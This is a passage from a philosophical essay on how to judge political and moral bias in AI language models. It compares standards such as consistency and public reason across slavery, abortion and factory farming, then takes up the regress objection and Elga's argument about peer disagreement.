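In the table, "against" means a model that defends the practice is in error by that standard, and "open" means the standard permits either conclusion. The teachers' criteria have separate rows because they give different results.

| Standard | Slavery in 1850 | Unequal lives | Abortion | Factory farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Against some defences | No result | Open | Against some defences |
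| Consistency | Against, fanatics aside | Against | Open | Against, if pigs are like dogs |
| Reasonable dispute | Against, with a good judge | Against | Open | Depends on the judge |
| Public dispute | Open | Against | Open | Open |
| Public reason | Against, if enslaved people count | Against, if foreigners count | Open | No result |
| Quality of reasoning | Against most defences | Against | Open | Open, if the answer considers animals |
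| Backtesting | Against | No result yet | No result yet | No result yet |

Valuing lives unequally is the clearest error. Five of the rows count against it, two of them without requiring any judgment about who is right in a political dispute, which is a good reason to welcome training that reduces it. A developer who relied on these standards could also correct false claims and one-sided reasoning about abortion, but would have no grounds for calling either side's conclusion an error.

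Public dispute is the worst of these standards because it is the only one that leaves open whether slavery was wrong. A model that used it to reach conclusions would have to treat any injustice as an open question for as long as a powerful party supported it.

Most of the conditions in the table concern who counts. Lincoln's argument depends on race being irrelevant, public reason requires a list of citizens, and a criterion about "everyone affected" requires someone to decide who is included. In 1850, people who left out the enslaved could have applied several of these standards carefully and still found nothing wrong. Critics of factory farming believe people are making the same mistake about animals, and opponents of abortion believe the same about fetuses. Including every possible candidate would not solve the problem, because the interests of a fetus and a pregnant woman can conflict,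 and someone would still have to decide how much each counts.

### The regress objection

A critic could object that choosing a standard already takes a moral side. If so, a developer who wants to choose fairly needs a second standard for choosing the first, a third for choosing the second, and so on. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the related point that researchers must write down the right values before they can measure how closely a model follows them, and that a widely used benchmark then shapes what people count as progress.

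*The Specification Trap* (2025) considers specifying how to settle conflicts between values instead of specifying the values themselves. But people also disagree about how to settle these conflicts. A religious believer may reject a procedure that gives scripture no weight, and a utilitarian may reject one that never allows anyone to override a right. Even if objective moral truths exist, that wouldn't help, because philosophers who believe in them disagree about what they are.

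The best reply is that some standards bind all sides, because people already rely on them when they argue. Calhoun cited the census, so he could not answer Jarvis by saying that facts don't matter. A party that complains when a chatbot mocks only its own candidates is appealing to consistency, so it must accept the same complaint from its opponents.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes theories that extend this idea. They can count a new value as an improvement on an old one if it repairs an error or omission that the person who held the old value would recognise. Nobody has to say in advance which values are better. The woman in the village improved her view of cockfighting in this way.

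This reply works for accuracy, consistency, and the parts of good reasoning that every side demands of its opponents. It doesn't work for public reason, because some believers refuse to set aside the convictions that matter most to them. It also doesn't work for public dispute, because the first people to campaign against slavery had no party behind them and no reason to accept a rule under which their view wouldn't count until they had one.

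Accuracy and consistency bind more people than any other standards, but they also settle the fewest disputes. They do not settle whether abortion is wrong, and they do not quite refute a fanatical slaveholder. To settle more, a developer has to add a judgment about who counts morally or which differences matter, and some people will reject that judgment.

Those judgments are still open to argument. Someone who says that pigs may be kept in crates for life because they cannot reason has to explain why babies, who cannot reason either, may not. Answering that babies are human replaces the claim about reasoning with one about species, and the person must then accept whatever else follows from the new claim. Arguing this way may not produce agreement, but it rules out some positions.

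The regress objection applies equally to a developer who moves every answer to the midpoint, because that is a choice of standard too.

### Elga on opponents who disagree about everything

Another argument for moving towards the midpoint on a question like abortion is that when two equally good judges disagree, perhaps each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. The philosopher Adam Elga defends this view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). If two friends with equally good eyesight watch a horse race from equally good seats and disagree about which horse won, neither should assume that the other made the mistake. If liberals and conservatives are equally good judges of abortion, a model should apparently be undecided between them.

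Elga thinks the argument fails for abortion. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. To treat Beth as an equally good judge, Ann must expect Beth to be as likely to be right as she is, without relying on her own reasoning about abortion. But the two also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants and how important rights are in ethics. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong about eight of ten such questions, it would be odd to give her an even chance of being right about abortion. Beth can say the same about Ann. Elga argues that if they set all of these questions aside, too little remains for either to judge how reliable the other is.

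If Elga is right, a developer cannot justify moving the model to the midpoint by assuming that the two sides are equally reliable. But his argument doesn't support the model's lean either. A left-leaning model would judge conservatives unreliable because of their other moral opinions, and a right-leaning model would judge liberals the same way. In each case, the model's confidence would depend on opinions it had absorbed from the same kind of text.

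Joshi's argument about party packages concerns unrelated opinions, so it does not apply to Ann and Beth. Unlike gun control, the treatment of dying infants is related to abortion, so Ann can reasonably take Beth's view of that treatment into account.

Ann and Beth can partly solve this problem by assessing each other on accuracy, consistency and quality of reasoning, which does not require them to agree first about souls or rights. If Beth makes no more factual mistakes than Ann, applies her principles as evenly and argues as carefully, Ann has a reason to take Beth's opinion seriously that does not depend on their moral disagreements. Chiu and colleagues' experts earned equal scores for opposite conclusions, which suggests that thoughtful opponents can often meet this test.

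A model in Ann's position should probably be less sure of its view on abortion, though it is hard to say by how much, since people can argue well and still be wrong. Being less sure does not require adopting a compromise. A model torn between thinking that abortion is a woman's right and thinking that it kills a person has no particular reason to conclude that abortion is acceptable until the twelfth week, a position that both Ann and Beth might reject.
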